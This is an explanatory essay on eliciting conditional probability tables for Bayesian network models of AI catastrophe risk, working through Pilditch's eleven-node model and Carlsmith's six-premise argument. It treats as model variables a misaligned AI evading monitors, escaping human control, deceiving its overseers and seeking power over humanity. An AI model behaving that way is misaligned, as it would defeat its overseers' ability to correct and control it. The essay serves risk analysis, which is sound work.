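# Eliciting conditional probability tables for AI catastrophe risk models

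## What a conditional probability table is and why it grows so fast

A conditional probability table (CPT) gives the probability of an event under each combination of the things that directly influence it. CPTs are the numerical part of a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables connected by arrows that never form a loop, with a probability table for each variable. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave the method its standard form in the 1980s. Modellers have since used it to diagnose liver disease, assess ecological risks and plan maintenance in nuclear plants. Recently they have begun to apply it to harm from advanced AI, starting with AI-assisted cyberattacks.

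A catastrophe caused by AI is too large and unfamiliar for anyone to judge its probability well in one go. A Bayesian network lets a modeller split it into the events that would lead up to it, estimate a probability for each, and combine them by arithmetic. There are almost no records to draw on for the numbers in the network's tables, so people have to estimate them. The number of questions they must answer about an event doubles each time the modeller adds another yes/no cause.

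### Three nodes and four rows

A simple network might have three variables, called nodes, each representing a yes/no question about the next ten years. Will a leading developer deploy a misaligned AI system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers did not intend (M)? Will the developers' monitoring fail, so that harmful actions by AI systems go unnoticed (F)? Will an AI system cause a catastrophe (C)? The modeller draws arrows from M and F to C, which makes M and F the parents of C, and C their child.

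M and F have no parents, so each needs only a marginal probability, the probability of an event with no condition attached. Suppose these are 20% for M and 30% for F (all numbers in this example are invented). C needs conditional probabilities, which are the probabilities of a catastrophe given each combination of outcomes for M and F. Two yes/no parents have four combinations, so the table for C has four rows.

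| Misaligned system deployed (M) | Monitoring fails (F) | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 20% | 80% |
| yes | no | 3% | 97% |
| no | yes | 1% | 99% |
| no | no | 0.25% | 99.75% |

Each row gives the child's probabilities for one combination of parent states. The probabilities in the last two rows are not zero because people could still misuse a system that has no bad goals of its own.

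One rule turns the tables into answers. The joint probability, which is the probability that all the variables take particular values together, is the product of each node's probability given its parents:

P(M, F, C) = P(M) × P(F) × P(C | M, F)

The upright bar means "given". The probability that a misaligned system is deployed, monitoring fails and a catastrophe follows is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.012. The other three combinations of parent states contribute 0.0042, 0.0024 and 0.0014, so the marginal probability of catastrophe is 0.02, or 2%. This is the average of the probabilities in the four rows, weighted by how likely each row's combination of parent states is (6%, 14%, 24% and 56%).

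The probability that any three events M, F and C all occur is P(M) × P(F | M) × P(C | M, F). The network uses P(F) in place of P(F | M) because it has no arrow from M to F. Leaving out that arrow assumes that knowing whether a system is misaligned doesn't change the probability that monitoring will fail. This assumption is doubtful, since a misaligned system might well try to evade its monitors. Adding the arrow would fix the problem, but the table for F would then need two rows instead of one.

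Missing arrows also save work. Fully describing ten yes/no variables takes 1,023 numbers if no arrows are missing, but only 19 if the modeller can arrange the variables in a chain, where each one after the first has a single parent. The saving depends on every node having few parents.

### Counting the rows

A table with one yes/no parent has two rows. Each additional yes/no parent doubles the number of rows, so a table with n yes/no parents has 2^n rows. If the child is also a yes/no event, each row needs only the probability of "yes", because the probability of "no" is one minus that number.

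*Structural Refinement of Bayesian Networks for Efficient Model Parameterisation* (Drury, Barons and Smith, 2025) gives a formula for how many probabilities a table needs when nodes can have any number of states. The number of rows is the product of the parents' numbers of states, and each row needs one fewer probability than the child has states. The last probability in a row follows from the others because they must add up to 1. A child with three states, say low, medium and high damage, therefore needs two numbers per row.

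| Parents | Rows, all parents yes/no | Rows, all parents three-state | Numbers to supply, parents and child all three-state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 27 | 54 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 486 |
| 8 | 256 | 6,561 | 13,122 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 118,098 |

(Some writers give 2^(n+1) for the yes/no case. They are counting both numbers in each row.)

In *User Interface Tools for Navigation in Conditional Probability Tables*, Wang and Druzdzel (2013) call it "not uncommon" for a node to have ten parents. Their example, a network for diagnosing liver disorders, has 94 variables and needed more than 3,700 numbers. Some nodes need far more numbers than others. A single yes/no node with eight parents has as many rows as 64 nodes with two parents each. In a model of AI catastrophe, the node with the most parents is likely to be the catastrophe itself, or something close to it, because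 so many factors affect it.

### Why people have to supply the numbers

Where good data exist, the modeller fills a row by finding all the recorded cases that match its combination of parent states and calculating the fraction in which the event happened. For example, the heart disease network that Drury and colleagues use as their test case is based on 205,087 health records of Spanish workers.

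Nobody can fill in the table for an AI catastrophe by counting past cases. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these events have not occurred and that near misses are poorly documented. A record with no events can still be useful, since many years without a biological attack put an upper limit on the yearly rate of attacks, an exception that Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. But if a row describes circumstances that have never arisen, the number of catastrophes and the number of cases are both zero, so the fraction is undefined.

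The substitute is elicitation, which means getting probabilities from people by a set procedure. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for AI as the standard recourse where historical data are lacking. Other fields use it too. Drury and colleagues cite a review of 69 environmental risk networks, of which 18 took their numbers from expert judgement alone and 41 combined judgement with data. Ecologists, though, have usually seen rivers and fish populations in states similar to those they are asked about.

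*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) lists as an advantage of Bayesian networks that they need no history of catastrophic failures. The calculations don't require one, since they work the same way on measured frequencies and on guesses. But without such a history, a wrong number in a row can stay there because there are no outcomes to check it against. Some rows can be informed by indirect evidence, such as incident reports, tests of what AI systems can do, and experiments in which people attempt a task with and without AI help. An expert still has to judge what that evidence implies for the row.

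### What a full table costs in hours

The best-documented rate for eliciting probabilities from experts comes from cancer medicine. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (van der Gaag, Renooij and colleagues, 2013) describes a network for choosing treatments for cancer of the oesophagus, with more than 70 uncertain variables and almost 3,000 probabilities. The researchers spent over a year, on and off, trying established ways of questioning their two oncologists, without success. They then designed a quicker method, with which the oncologists gave 150 to 200 probabilities an hour. Two months of fortnightly interviews covered 40 of the variables, or about a thousand probabilities. The researchers spent some ten hours preparing for each two-hour interview, so the work took more of their time than the experts'.

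Van der Gaag and colleagues treated these answers as rough first drafts. The 40-variable network built from them matched the recorded cancer stage for 61% of 155 patients. The oncologists could also draw on years of practice with such patients, while someone answering questions about AI catastrophes has to think through each scenario from scratch. Ten minutes per row seems a modest assumption, since it allows time to read the scenario and write down a reason. The table compares this assumption with the oncologists' rate.

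| Yes/no parents | Rows | One expert, at 150–200 answers an hour | One expert, at ten minutes an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1–2 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 3 | 8 | 2–3 minutes | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 5 | 32 | 10–13 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| 8 | 256 | 1.3–1.7 hours | 43 hours |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5–7 hours | 171 hours |

These hours are for one person answering once. Modellers usually want several experts, and the common protocols have them answer, discuss and answer again. At ten minutes a row, nine experts would need about 770 hours in total for two rounds on one eight-parent table.

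Recent practice suggests that the slower column is more realistic for AI. For *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. For a model of a ransomware attack on a smaller company, each specialist had to estimate ten quantities at five levels of AI capability, which amounts to ten tables of five rows, or 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, a degree of confidence and a written rationale. The researchers report that the two rounds take weeks or months, and they shortened the list by skipping any quantity whose probability without AI was already 85% or more. A single full table with eight yes/no parents has 256 rows, about five times the 50 in this exercise.

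A shortage of time can also change the model itself. *Approaches for Reducing Expert Burden in Bayesian Network Parameterization* (Blomaard, Nane and Hanea, 2025) describes a network of bee numbers in Britain for which ten experts gave 32 values over two rounds. The network's builders had wanted finer distinctions among the causes but gave these up so that the experts could finish in time.

### Rows that are hard to answer at all

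More hours would not solve the whole problem, because many rows describe situations that nobody has pictured. *Generating Conditional Probabilities for Bayesian Networks*, by Das, gives the example of a company whose efficiency depends on staff morale, staff training and the skill of its managers. With five levels for each, the table has 125 rows. One row describes a firm with very poor training, very poor management and very high morale. Drawing on work by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, Das argues that people judge such cases by recalling examples or imagining how the situation would play out. For this firm, they can do neither until they revise their idea of how companies work, which leaves them confused.

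Models of AI catastrophe easily produce rows like this. If "developers race without restraint" and "governments strictly enforce a treaty limiting AI" are both parents of the same node, both are true in a quarter of its rows. The problem is milder when the causes are unrelated, as when either a burglary or an earthquake may set off an alarm. Modellers devised noisy-OR, a formula that builds the whole table from one number per cause, for such cases, but the causes in an AI catastrophe model are rarely so separate.

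Van der Gaag and colleagues ran into a version of this problem when their oncologists found it almost impossible to imagine a hundred patients with the same rare combination of symptoms. Short written descriptions worked better because they reminded the oncologists of individual patients. AI experts have no past catastrophes to recall in the same way.

Long tables also tire experts. Das observes that an expert's consecutive answers are mostly consistent with each other, but answers far apart in the table often are not, because a bored or tired expert does not apply the same standard throughout.

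Experts can make a subtler error even in short tables. *Designing a Bayesian Network for Preventive Maintenance from Expert Opinions* (Celeux, Corset and colleagues, 2009), which modelled wear in the cooling system of French nuclear reactors, reports that experts often answer a conditional question with the marginal probability. For example, experts can say how likely throat cancer is in a smoker and how likely it is overall, but when asked about a non-smoker, most tend to give the overall figure again. If smoking raises the risk, that answer must be too high, because the overall figure is a weighted average of the figures for smokers and non-smokers. Celeux and colleagues draw this observation from practice and do not measure how common the error is.

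In the AI example, an expert would most naturally make the same mistake in the last row, where no misaligned system is deployed and monitoring works. An expert who believes the overall chance of catastrophe is 2% may well write 2% there instead of 0.25%. That row has 56% of the weight, so the network's total rises from 2% to 3%, which contradicts the expert's own belief. Larger tables have more rows where this mistake can occur, since at least one cause is absent in every row except one. With ten yes/no parents, that is 1,023 rows out of 1,024.

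## A complete set of tables for one AI catastrophe model, worked through

Few models of AI catastrophe are published with all their tables. *Uncertainty, Structure, and Optimal Integration* includes every table for its model. Toby Pilditch, who specialises in modelling how people reason under uncertainty, posted it on 1 November 2022 as an entry for an essay prize on AI risk. The model is a network of eleven yes/no nodes, small enough for a reader to work from the tables to the final figure with a calculator.

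Pilditch made these estimates weeks before the release of ChatGPT. In the 2023 revision, he said that the GPT models had probably raised several of the inputs, especially the chance that building such a system is feasible, and he left out the headline figure for 2070. The numbers below show how a set of tables works and are not a guide to the risk today. Pilditch, who says he is an expert on complex inference and not on AI, filled in every table himself, borrowing from earlier analyses where he could.

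Pilditch objects that those analyses multiply a single chain of probabilities and so hide some of the causes. In his example, there is a 30% chance that building an artificial general intelligence (AGI) is feasible and an 80% chance that someone builds one if it is, which gives 24%. He then adds a second parent, whether anyone has an incentive to build it (60%). A feasible AGI now has a 90% chance of being built with an incentive and 5% without. The answer falls to 16.8%, and Pilditch calls the 24% an overestimate. But the new rows imply that the chance of a build, given feasibility, is 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%, where the first version had 80%. The answer fell because he changed that estimate, and a different pair of rows could have raised it. The extra parent does help by making the modeller write down an assumption about incentives that was implicit in the 80%.

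### The eleven nodes

Pilditch borrows his layout from criminal law, where a prosecutor looks for means, motive and opportunity. An AGI's means are enough power to cause a catastrophe, its motive is a misaligned goal, and its opportunity is the ability to escape human control. Because AGI does not exist yet, he also includes whether anyone builds it and whether people have an incentive to build and deploy it.

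| Node | "Yes" means | Parents |
|---|---|---|
| Viable design | A design exists for an AGI that can plan and understand its strategic situation | none (65%) |
| Feasible build | The computing power and money are sufficient | none (65%) |
| Susceptible system | The system the AGI works within has "levers" that could bring about a catastrophe | none (20%) |
| System blindness | The people deploying the AGI do not understand that system | none (40%) |
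| Opacity | The same people cannot see what the AGI is capable of | none (50%) |
| Misaligned goals | The AGI pursues goals its makers did not intend | viable design, system blindness |
| Escape from control | The AGI can get round human control | viable design, system blindness |
| Power | The AGI could cause a catastrophe | viable design, susceptible system |
| Incentive | People want to build and deploy the AGI | misaligned goals, escape from control, power, opacity |
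| Built | Someone builds the AGI | incentive, feasible build, viable design |
| Catastrophe | A misaligned AGI causes an existential catastrophe | misaligned goals, escape from control, power, built, incentive |

The percentages are the marginal probabilities for 2070. Pilditch calls them priors and gives each a standard deviation (SD) of 14.16 percentage points, so 65% represents a range of roughly 50% to 80%. He sets the priors for other years along straight lines through these values.

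For two of the nodes, Pilditch asks for the opposite probability to the one he enters. For system blindness, he asks how likely the people deploying the AGI are to understand the target system, but the 40% he enters is the probability that they do not. An expert who agreed with him completely and took the question literally would answer 60%, and entering that answer unchanged would raise the final figure by about a tenth. The opacity question is reversed in the same way, but this doesn't affect the result because the value entered is 50%.

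### The tables

The table for misaligned goals has four rows.

| Viable design | System blindness | Misaligned goals | SD (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 80% | 10 |
| yes | no | 60% | 10 |
| no | yes | 0% | 0 |
| no | no | 0% | 0 |

The last two rows are zero because without a viable design there is no AGI to have goals. A structural zero is a row like these, which logic sets to zero because a necessary condition is missing. For the other two rows, Pilditch reasons that an AGI able to plan is very likely to end up with misaligned goals, and that people who understand the system it will work in can lower the chance somewhat, for instance by learning from earlier partial failures.

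The table for escape from control has the same parents and the same four numbers. The table for power has only one row above zero. Given a viable design and a susceptible system, the AGI has enough power with probability 100%, with an SD of 5 points to allow for some unforeseen interruption.

Incentive has four parents, and it is the only table that logic does nothing to shorten.

| Misaligned goals | Power | Opacity | Escape from control | Incentive | SD (points) |
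|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 80% | 10 |
| yes | yes | yes | no | 80% | 10 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 1% | 5 |
| yes | yes | no | no | 60% | 10 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 80% | 10 |
| yes | no | yes | no | 80% | 10 |
| yes | no | no | yes | 1% | 5 |
| yes | no | no | no | 70% | 10 |
| no | yes | yes | yes | 80% | 10 |
| no | yes | yes | no | 80% | 10 |
| no | yes | no | yes | 30% | 10 |
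| no | yes | no | no | 70% | 10 |
| no | no | yes | yes | 80% | 10 |
| no | no | yes | no | 80% | 10 |
| no | no | no | yes | 70% | 10 |
| no | no | no | no | 80% | 10 |

These sixteen rows hold far fewer than sixteen judgements, because nine of them share the value 80%. In eight of the nine, opacity is "yes", so the people deploying the AGI cannot see its dangerous features and are not put off by them. In the ninth, they can see clearly and there is nothing dangerous to see. In the other seven rows people know about some danger, and Pilditch calls his numbers for these speculative. If the AGI is known to have misaligned goals and to be able to escape control, the chance of an incentive drops to 1%, because nobody would want a machine that neither does what they intend nor lets them stop it. He thinks a known lack of control puts people off more than known misalignment does. A powerful AGI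 that is misaligned but controllable keeps a 60% chance of an incentive, while one with good goals that nobody could stop has only 30%. Another expert might well reverse that order.

The 1% rows make it unclear what the node means. The question is whether "we (humanity)" will want to build and deploy an AGI, yet a single reckless company could do so. Pilditch accounts for competition in the next node's table. There, if a build is feasible and a design exists, the probability that someone builds the AGI is 95% with an incentive and 50% without one. His reasons for the 50% include competition between developers and curiosity, but many people would call competition an incentive. Two experts who agreed about how the world works could therefore fill in these two tables differently, depending on which table they used to account for competition.

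The catastrophe node has five parents and 32 rows, and the probability of catastrophe is zero in 30 of them. Catastrophe requires that an AGI has been built, has misaligned goals, can escape control, and has enough power. When all four conditions hold, the probability is 95% (SD 5) if there is an incentive to deploy the AGI and 10% (SD 10) if there is not. Pilditch keeps the second probability above zero because people might deploy the AGI by mistake, because it deceived them, or with bad intentions. He gives a plausible range of 0% to 40% for this row.

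### Counting the entries

| Node | Rows | Structural zeros | Rows above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned goals | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Escape from control | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Power | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Incentive | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Built | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Catastrophe | 32 | 30 | 2 |
| Total | 68 | 43 | 25 |

Including the five priors, the model has 73 entries, compared with 2,047 for eleven yes/no variables with no arrows missing. Logic fixes 43 of the 73, and the modeller has to find the other 30, which are the five priors and 25 rows of the conditional tables. The incentive table holds 16 of those 25 rows, while the largest table, twice its size, is among those that need the fewest probabilities.

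Some of the zeros follow from how the final event is defined. Pilditch's final node covers only catastrophes that a misaligned AGI causes, not misuse by people, so any row without misaligned goals is zero. Other zeros depend more on wording. An AGI has no power to cause a catastrophe if the system around it lacks the necessary levers, but a capable AGI might find or create levers that nobody had counted. The zero then holds only if "susceptible" covers levers that do not exist yet. An expert who doubts this cannot show it in the power table, because the row is fixed at 0% with an SD of 0. They would have to raise the 20% for a susceptible system instead.

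Pilditch coloured his entries by origin. Green entries follow from logic, yellow entries are informed by earlier analyses, and orange entries are his own placeholders, which experts had not yet examined. Based on the reasons he gives in the text, the 68 rows divide roughly as follows.

| Basis | Rows | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 44 | The 43 zeros and the 100% row for power |
| Earlier analyses | 14 | The 60% and 80% rows for misaligned goals and for escape from control (4); the 80% rows for incentive (9); the 95% row for catastrophe |
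| His own judgement | 10 | The other incentive rows (7); both rows above zero for an AGI being built; the 10% row for catastrophe |

The middle group has weaker support than its label suggests. Most of it goes back to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which argues through six premises that AI systems seeking power could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. For the 60% and 80% rows, Pilditch cites the report's discussion of why systems that plan might have misaligned goals, but he gives no source for the figures themselves. He says the 95% for catastrophe is in line with Carlsmith's estimate of an existential catastrophe once a misaligned AGI is active. But Carlsmith's last premise assumes that AI systems have already permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity, and the only question left is whether that counts as an existential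 catastrophe. Pilditch's row starts earlier, with an AGI that could do this and that people want to deploy. If the 95% comes from Carlsmith's last premise, it is an estimate for an easier question than the one in Pilditch's row.

The 65% prior for feasibility comes from a 2020 forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and the 65% prior for a viable design follows Carlsmith. Pilditch set the other three priors after weighing arguments in both directions. He singles out the 20% prior for a susceptible system as needing more research.

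### The 2070 figure by hand

Pilditch's software drew 10,000 sets of inputs for each year, ran the network on each set and averaged the results. For 2070, it gave a 1.68% probability of catastrophe, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. Nearly the same answer can be calculated in five steps from the printed estimates alone.

A catastrophe requires a viable design, a feasible build, a susceptible system and enough power. The first three have no parents, so their probabilities multiply, and the fourth is certain once a design and a susceptible system are there:

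0.65 × 0.65 × 0.20 × 1.00 = 0.0845

The AGI must also have misaligned goals and be able to escape control. Both depend on system blindness, so the calculation takes the two cases separately and adds them. With blindness (40%) each has a probability of 80%, and without it (60%) each has a probability of 60%:

0.4 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.256 + 0.216 = 0.472

The two remaining events are that someone builds the AGI and that the catastrophe follows. Incentive is a parent of both, so it also needs two cases. The probability that both events happen is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 with an incentive and 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05 without one.

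The chance of an incentive depends in turn on opacity. At this point in the calculation the AGI is misaligned, powerful and able to escape control, so only two of the sixteen rows in the incentive table still apply. The chance of an incentive is 80% if people cannot see the danger and 1% if they can.

- Danger hidden: 0.80 × 0.9025 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.732
- Danger visible: 0.01 × 0.9025 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0585

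Opacity is 50%, so the two count equally, and their average is 0.3953. The last step multiplies the three parts together:

0.0845 × 0.472 × 0.3953 = 0.0158, or 1.58%

This calculation uses only 16 of the 73 entries, namely the five priors and eleven rows. About 91% of the total comes from one route, in which the danger is hidden, people want the AGI, and someone builds it. The other fourteen incentive rows don't affect the 1.58%, because each describes an AGI that lacks at least one feature needed for a catastrophe.

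Those fourteen rows do affect the chance that someone builds an AGI. Averaged over every kind of AGI the model allows, the probability of an incentive, given a viable design, is 58.1%. A feasible build with a viable design then goes ahead with probability 0.581 × 0.95 + 0.419 × 0.50 = 0.762. Multiplying by 0.65 × 0.65 gives a 32.2% chance that someone builds an AGI, compared with Pilditch's sampled 31.55% (SD 10.02). Dividing the overall probability of catastrophe, 1.58%, by 32.2% gives a 4.9% probability of catastrophe if someone has built an AGI. His figure is 5.32% (SD 3.42), which he kept in 2023. For 2100, with the priors still rising, he reports 6.53% overall and 11.22% given an AGI.

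The 1.58% depends partly on old forecasts about technology. It would rise to 3.7% if design and feasibility were both certain and nothing else changed. Even 3.7% would not be a current estimate, because the other three priors date from the same month in 2022.

The gap between 1.58% and 1.68% is too large to be chance, because an average over 10,000 draws should be accurate to about 0.01 points. Uncertainty about the inputs does not explain it on its own. Each entry is multiplied by other entries but never by itself, so if the draws are independent and average out to the printed values, the result must average out to 1.58%. Some of the draws therefore probably do not average out to the printed values. A 1% entry with an SD of 5 points can rise much further than it can fall. If the draws follow a bell curve and the software discards any below 0% or above 100%, that entry averages 4.4%, the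 10% row for catastrophe averages 12.9%, and the 20% for a susceptible system averages 22.3%. The entries close to 100% move down, which offsets part of the rise. Together, these shifts give 1.70%, very near the published figure. This explanation is an inference, since Pilditch's software accepts other distributions too, but a range placed around an extreme probability can easily change the probability itself.

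### What no row can express

The step that gave 0.472 multiplied the probability of misaligned goals by the probability of escape from control. This is valid only because the graph has no arrow between the two, which makes them independent given the values of design and blindness.

The tables neither support nor contradict this. With blindness, 80% of viable designs produce misaligned goals and 80% can escape control, and these figures would be the same whether the two groups overlapped completely or as little as possible. The catastrophe table gives the chance of a catastrophe when both features are present, but not how often they occur together.

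| Relation between misaligned goals and escape from control | Both, with blindness | Both, without blindness | Average | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (as in the graph) | 64% | 36% | 47.2% | 1.58% |
| Always together | 80% | 60% | 68% | 2.27% |
| Together as seldom as possible | 60% | 20% | 36% | 1.20% |

Perfect overlap is an extreme case, but overlap seems more likely than its opposite. Pilditch gives nearly the same reasons in both tables: a design able to plan and to understand its strategic situation, and people who fail to learn from earlier warnings. He also warns at length against treating propositions as separate when they share a common cause. His graph captures part of the link because the two nodes share both their parents. Across all cases, the probability that both features occur is 30.7%, compared with 19.5% if they were independent and 44.2% if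 they always occurred together. Capturing the rest would require an arrow from misaligned goals to escape from control. The escape node would then have eight rows, four of them structural zeros, and an expert would have to judge the other four instead of the current two.

The same thing happens with the two 65% priors, where it matters slightly more. Viable design and feasible build have no parents and no arrow between them, so the chance of both is 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%. But Carlsmith's figure, "something like 65%", is for it being possible and financially feasible to develop such systems before 2070, which already covers both nodes. He describes Cotra's figure as more than 65% for the development of "transformative AI", which also requires a design. Pilditch multiplied two estimates of roughly the same event as though they were independent. If a viable design and a feasible build always occurred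 together, the hand result would be 2.4%. If misaligned goals and escape from control also always occurred together, it would be 3.5%, more than double the original, and every printed probability would still be correct.

Pilditch also computes each year separately, and he notes that the probability of catastrophe by 2070, given an AGI, doesn't depend on when the AGI was built. An AGI built in 2045 would have had 25 years to cause a catastrophe and one built in 2069 only one year, but both get the same 5.32%. He suggests dynamic Bayesian networks, which repeat the nodes for each period and connect the periods with arrows, though these need larger tables.

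## Asking fewer questions by changing the structure

Adding arrows to Pilditch's network would make it more realistic, but it would also make its tables longer. Modellers who have to question real experts usually need shorter tables. Before asking for any probabilities, they can shorten the tables by redrawing the diagram or by deciding that some rows are zero or equal to each other. Each of these changes rests on an assumption about the world, and experts who disagree with it can't record that in the shortened tables.

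### A chain of necessary premises

Describing only one route to catastrophe reduces the number of questions the most. Carlsmith does this with six premises about the years up to 2070, giving each a probability on the assumption that all the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability, given the premises above | All premises so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power over people would bring them | 65% | 65% |
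| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
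| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

These are Carlsmith's numbers from 2021. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A network of six yes/no events, with an arrow from each event to every later one, has tables of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 rows, or 63 in total. Carlsmith fills in one row of each table, the one where every earlier premise is true. Each of his figures already takes the earlier premises as given, so he can multiply them without assuming that the premises are independent. The product of these six numbers is the probability that all six premises are true, and the other 57 rows don't affect it.

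The other rows matter if the question is how likely AI systems are to cause an existential catastrophe by any route. The chain gives that probability only if a catastrophe is impossible whenever any premise is false. Logic guarantees this in some cases, since premise 6, for instance, cannot be true without premise 5, but not for premises 2 and 3. Carlsmith points out that people might build such systems out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or accidentally deploy a system that did not look attractive. Systems that fall short of the definition in premise 1 might also seek power. He therefore calls his result a lower bound and suggests adding a percentage point or two for such routes. The estimate still excludes catastrophes that do not centre on power-seeking AI, such as AI giving the wrong people too much power.

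At least one premise is false in 94.9% of cases, so an extra percentage point or two implies an average chance of catastrophe of about 1–2% in those cases. A modeller could ask for this average directly as a seventh number, but it would be hard to estimate because it covers both worlds where nobody can build such systems (35%) and worlds where the systems have done a trillion dollars of damage without taking over (8%).

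Carlsmith's appendix lets us recover one of the missing rows. Its shorter version of the argument leaves out the incentives and gives premise 3 a probability of 35% instead of 40%. Cases with strong incentives contribute 0.8 × 40% = 32 points of the 35. The other 3 points must come from the 20% of cases without strong incentives, so premise 3 has a probability of about 15% in those cases. This estimate is sensitive to rounding (34% in place of 35% would give 10%), but it is clearly not zero. Pilditch's tables also allow premise 3 to hold without strong incentives. A chain that requires an incentive would lose this route, which supplies about 7.5% of his total.

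### Rows that are equal in one context

A modeller can also skip rows without setting anything to zero when one parent's state makes the other parents irrelevant. *Context-Specific Independence in Bayesian Networks* (Boutilier, Friedman and colleagues, 2013) formally defines this. Two variables have context-specific independence if they are independent given particular values of a third variable, called the context, even if they are dependent given its other values. In the paper's example, a node X has three yes/no parents, U, V and W. When U is "yes", the probability of X is the same for all four combinations of V and W, so one number replaces four and the table shrinks from eight rows to five.

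Eight questions would have been enough to fill Pilditch's sixteen-row table for incentive. The probability is 80% in all eight rows with opacity, so one question could cover them. Without opacity, if the AGI is both misaligned and able to escape control, the probability is 1% regardless of its power, so one question could cover those two rows. The other six rows need one question each.

The assumption behind the first saving may not hold. A more powerful AGI is presumably more useful, and people might notice its usefulness but not its danger. The incentive would then be stronger in the rows with power, but a table with a single entry for opacity can't represent that difference.

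Boutilier and colleagues recommend writing such tables as trees of questions, because the branches read like rules and people find the questions natural to answer. A tree for Pilditch's catastrophe node would cover his four necessary conditions one at a time, and any "no" would end the branch with a probability of zero. Four "yes" answers would lead to a question about the incentive. The tree would have six end points, compared with 32 rows in the table.

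The order in which a tree splits on the parents affects how many questions it saves. *Exploiting Contextual Independence in Probabilistic Inference* gives a 16-row table with four yes/no parents and only six different numbers. A tree for this table needs six end points if it begins with parent A, but eight if it begins with parent B. Boutilier and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, a tree can be exponentially larger than the most compact description of the same table.

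### Intermediate nodes

Trees do not help when every parent matters in every row. In that case, modellers often insert an intermediate node that combines several parents, so the child has fewer direct parents. This method is called parent divorcing, and *Exploiting Causal Independence in Bayesian Network Inference* credits it to Olesen and colleagues in 1989.

Suppose a catastrophe node has six yes/no parents and therefore 64 rows. If the modeller connects three of the parents to one new yes/no node and the other three to another, each new node has eight rows and the catastrophe node has four, for a total of 20. With twelve parents in four groups of three, the total falls from 4,096 to 48.

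Defining the new node by a logical rule reduces the number of questions further. Drury and colleagues mention a well-known medical example with a node for "tuberculosis or lung cancer", which is "yes" whenever either disease is present, so experts don't need to estimate its probabilities. If rules defined both new nodes in the six-parent example, only the four rows of the catastrophe node would be left to estimate.

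Splitting the parents into groups reproduces the full table exactly only under certain conditions, which Drury, Barons and Smith (2025) set out in *Surjective Independence of Causal Influences for Local Bayesian Network Structures*. Once the states of the intermediate nodes are known, the original parents must give no further information about the child. Each intermediate node must depend only on the parents in its own group, and the intermediate nodes must be independent of each other once all the parents are known. They must also have no separate link to the rest of the network. For two intermediate nodes A and B, each probability in the full table is then a sum over the four combinations of their states:

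P(C | all parents) = sum of P(C | A, B) × P(A | group 1) × P(B | group 2)

A shorter test, from *Bayesian Network Enhanced with Structural Reliability Methods* (2012), is whether a single variable can represent the joint influence of the whole group.

The groups can still interact as wholes, through the four rows of the final table. The method fails when a particular parent in one group interacts with a particular parent in the other. Suppose the parents in one group are whether a system is deceptive and whether it is very fast, and the parents in the other are whether its overseers rely on the system's own reports and whether they take days to shut it down. Deception is dangerous only if the overseers rely on the reports, and speed is dangerous only if shutdown is slow. The table below gives invented probabilities of catastrophe for cases with one problem from each group.

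| | Overseers rely on the system's reports | Shutdown takes days |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive system | 20% | 2% |
| Fast system | 2% | 20% |

A modeller who groups the four parents by subject would create one node for "dangerous system" and another for "weak oversight". The probability is 2% whenever at least one side has no problem. If an expert considers the two kinds of system equally dangerous and the two weaknesses equally serious, all four cells that pair one kind of system with one weakness receive the same figure.

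Changing the numbers cannot fix this. A deceptive system carries a 2% risk both when shutdown is slow and when there is no weakness. To reproduce that, slow shutdown must leave the probability of "weak oversight" unchanged, but then it cannot raise the risk from a fast system to 20%.

Regrouping solves the problem. Deception and reliance on reports go into a node for "overseers are deceived", while speed and slow shutdown go into one for "system outruns shutdown". This grouping reproduces the full table exactly with 12 numbers instead of 16, the same number as the first grouping. Drury and colleagues likewise advise putting interacting parents in the same group. In AI risk models, facts about the AI often interact with facts about the people overseeing it, so the two often belong together, though it is tempting to separate them.

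Drury and colleagues also warn that an intermediate node may not correspond to anything real, which makes questions about its probability ambiguous. Two experts could agree about every safeguard and still disagree about whether the result counts as "weak oversight". Drury and colleagues recommend first agreeing on a rule such as "either" or "both" in ordinary conversation, and adding probabilities to the node only if the experts find the rule too rigid.

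### Dropping parents and merging states

The simplest way to ask fewer questions is to remove the arrow from a parent that has little effect on the child. Removing one of six yes/no parents halves the table from 64 rows to 32. This assumes that, with the other parents fixed, the removed parent would not change the child's probability.

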